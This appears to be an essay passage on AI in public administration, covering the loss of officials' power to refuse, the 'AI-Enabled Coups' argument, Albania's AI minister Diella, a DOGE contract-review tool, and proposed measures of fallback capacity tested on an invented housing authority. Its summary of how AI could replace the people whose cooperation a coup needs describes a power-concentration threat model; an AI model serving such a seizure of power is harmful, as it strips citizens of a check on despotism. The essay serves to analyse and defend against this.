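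Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required the office to standardise others, and the office gradually became a "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials enter each case into fixed templates and decision trees. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software makes nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers hold the discretion.

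This would have helped the girl who could sew and anyone an official disliked. The officials could no longer alter a decision, but somebody in the organisation could still read the rule and rewrite it. When a model learns its priorities in training, even its designers may be unable to read and rewrite them reliably. If an outside company trained the model, the government may no longer hold the discretion at all.

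### Officials who can refuse

David Hume argued in 1741 that a tyrant might force his subjects to obey but needed his own guards to follow him willingly. Gene Sharp based his theory of nonviolent resistance on the same point in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Rulers depend on soldiers and officials to carry out orders, so widespread refusal can bring them down. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

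In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. AI systems can also refuse, as language models already do with some requests. But the people who train and instruct a model strongly influence what it refuses, so the power to refuse may pass from thousands of people to a few. Mann had already observed that greater infrastructural power makes despotic power over individuals and minorities more likely.

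One way to track this is to count the people who must cooperate before an order takes effect. Suppose a manager at the invented housing authority wants to reject every application from one district, which would be illegal. Before the AI system, the manager would have needed nearly all 40 caseworkers to cooperate. If ten had refused, they would still have handled about a quarter of the district's applications properly. Now a single engineer could add the order to the system's instructions. The caseworkers could still overrule the rejections, but only if they noticed them.

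A higher count isn't always better, because the count measures how much officials can block, including things they ought to do. In 2015, for example, a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples.

### What Albania's AI minister decides

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Fortune (2025) reported the government's claim that the system would help fight corruption in public spending. In a speech to parliament, Diella's avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them".

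There is little sign that Diella has replaced anyone. According to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción*, Diella began as a chatbot on the government's services website, and a year after its appointment as minister it had no staff or budget of its own. The head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency said the procurement project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. None of these accounts describes a tender that Diella has decided.

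The start date is also unclear. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the economy minister as saying that AI use in procurement would begin that autumn. An undated notice on a government site, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, describes it as an aim for the autumn of the following year.

People therefore still seem to control Albanian procurement. Prosecutors are investigating officials at the agency that built and runs Diella over alleged bid-rigging, although Vanguardia reports no evidence that anyone used Diella for it. The government has never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. If Diella does start to decide tenders, the people who control it may gain power without having to answer for how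 they use it.

Rama has since announced a second procurement system. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. This is a real safeguard, but checking a finished evaluation takes less skill than producing one, so it wouldn't show whether officials could still run a tender themselves. To find out, the procurement agency would have to let them run a few without the system. The same question arises about Albania's use of AI to translate laws and align them with EU law, which *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) mentions.

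In June 2025, ProPublica reported that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency had written an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 for possible cancellation. The department has said that career staff take part in its contract reviews, so they apparently kept a formal right to object. How much influence that right gave them depends on how many of the marked contracts they tried to save and how many they saved.

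### Fallback capacity and the time to restore manual work

Two further measures would show how well staff could work without the AI system, which output figures don't show. Fallback capacity is the share of the normal workload that staff could process to the usual standard without the system. Time to restore manual work is how long they would need to get back to the full workload. Moon and Boudreaux advise assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, and these measures would help quantify that.

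In the invented authority's shutdown drill, staff could rank 250 applications a week by hand. But somebody also has to check the documents, make a decision and write to the applicant, and the system now prepares much of this work too. To measure the whole job, an outsider gives caseworkers a few random applications each week to process from start to finish without the system. Each application takes an hour and 40 minutes on average. The authority has 100 caseworker hours a week for this work, so it could process 60 of the 400 weekly applications, which is a fallback capacity of 15%.

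Staff could process the 50 or so urgent applications each week if they knew which ones they were. Without the system, they would have to check all 400. At five minutes each, this would take 33 hours and leave time to process only 40.

The time to restore manual work can differ greatly between two authorities with the same fallback capacity. Suppose the first authority moved its experienced caseworkers to other departments and can call them back, while the second has to hire and train new ones. In both, capacity rises by the same amount each week until it reaches 400:

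| | Staff can be called back | Staff must be hired and trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback capacity | 15% | 15% |
| Weekly rise in capacity | 42.5 applications | 5 applications |
| Time to restore manual work | 8 weeks | 68 weeks |
| Backlog by then | 1,530 | 11,730 |

The second authority can't realistically stop using AI, although it can leave its supplier. It could install another supplier's system in 39 weeks, so it would probably do that and never restore manual work.

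A fallback may also have to last much longer than a drill. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems and staff went back to pen and paper. The service needed about four months to restore its systems fully. The attack hit ordinary computers, and many of the staff had presumably worked on paper before. An office that has used AI for ten years may have few people left who have done the work without it.

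No public body needs a fallback capacity of 100% for everything, because the spare staff would cost most of what the system saves. A sensible minimum depends on which work can't wait. The authority might require enough capacity to find and process the 50 urgent applications. That takes about 117 hours a week, and it has 100, so it could close the gap with one more part-time caseworker. It should also choose at random which caseworkers take the weekly test. Otherwise, managers could keep one well-trained team just to pass it.
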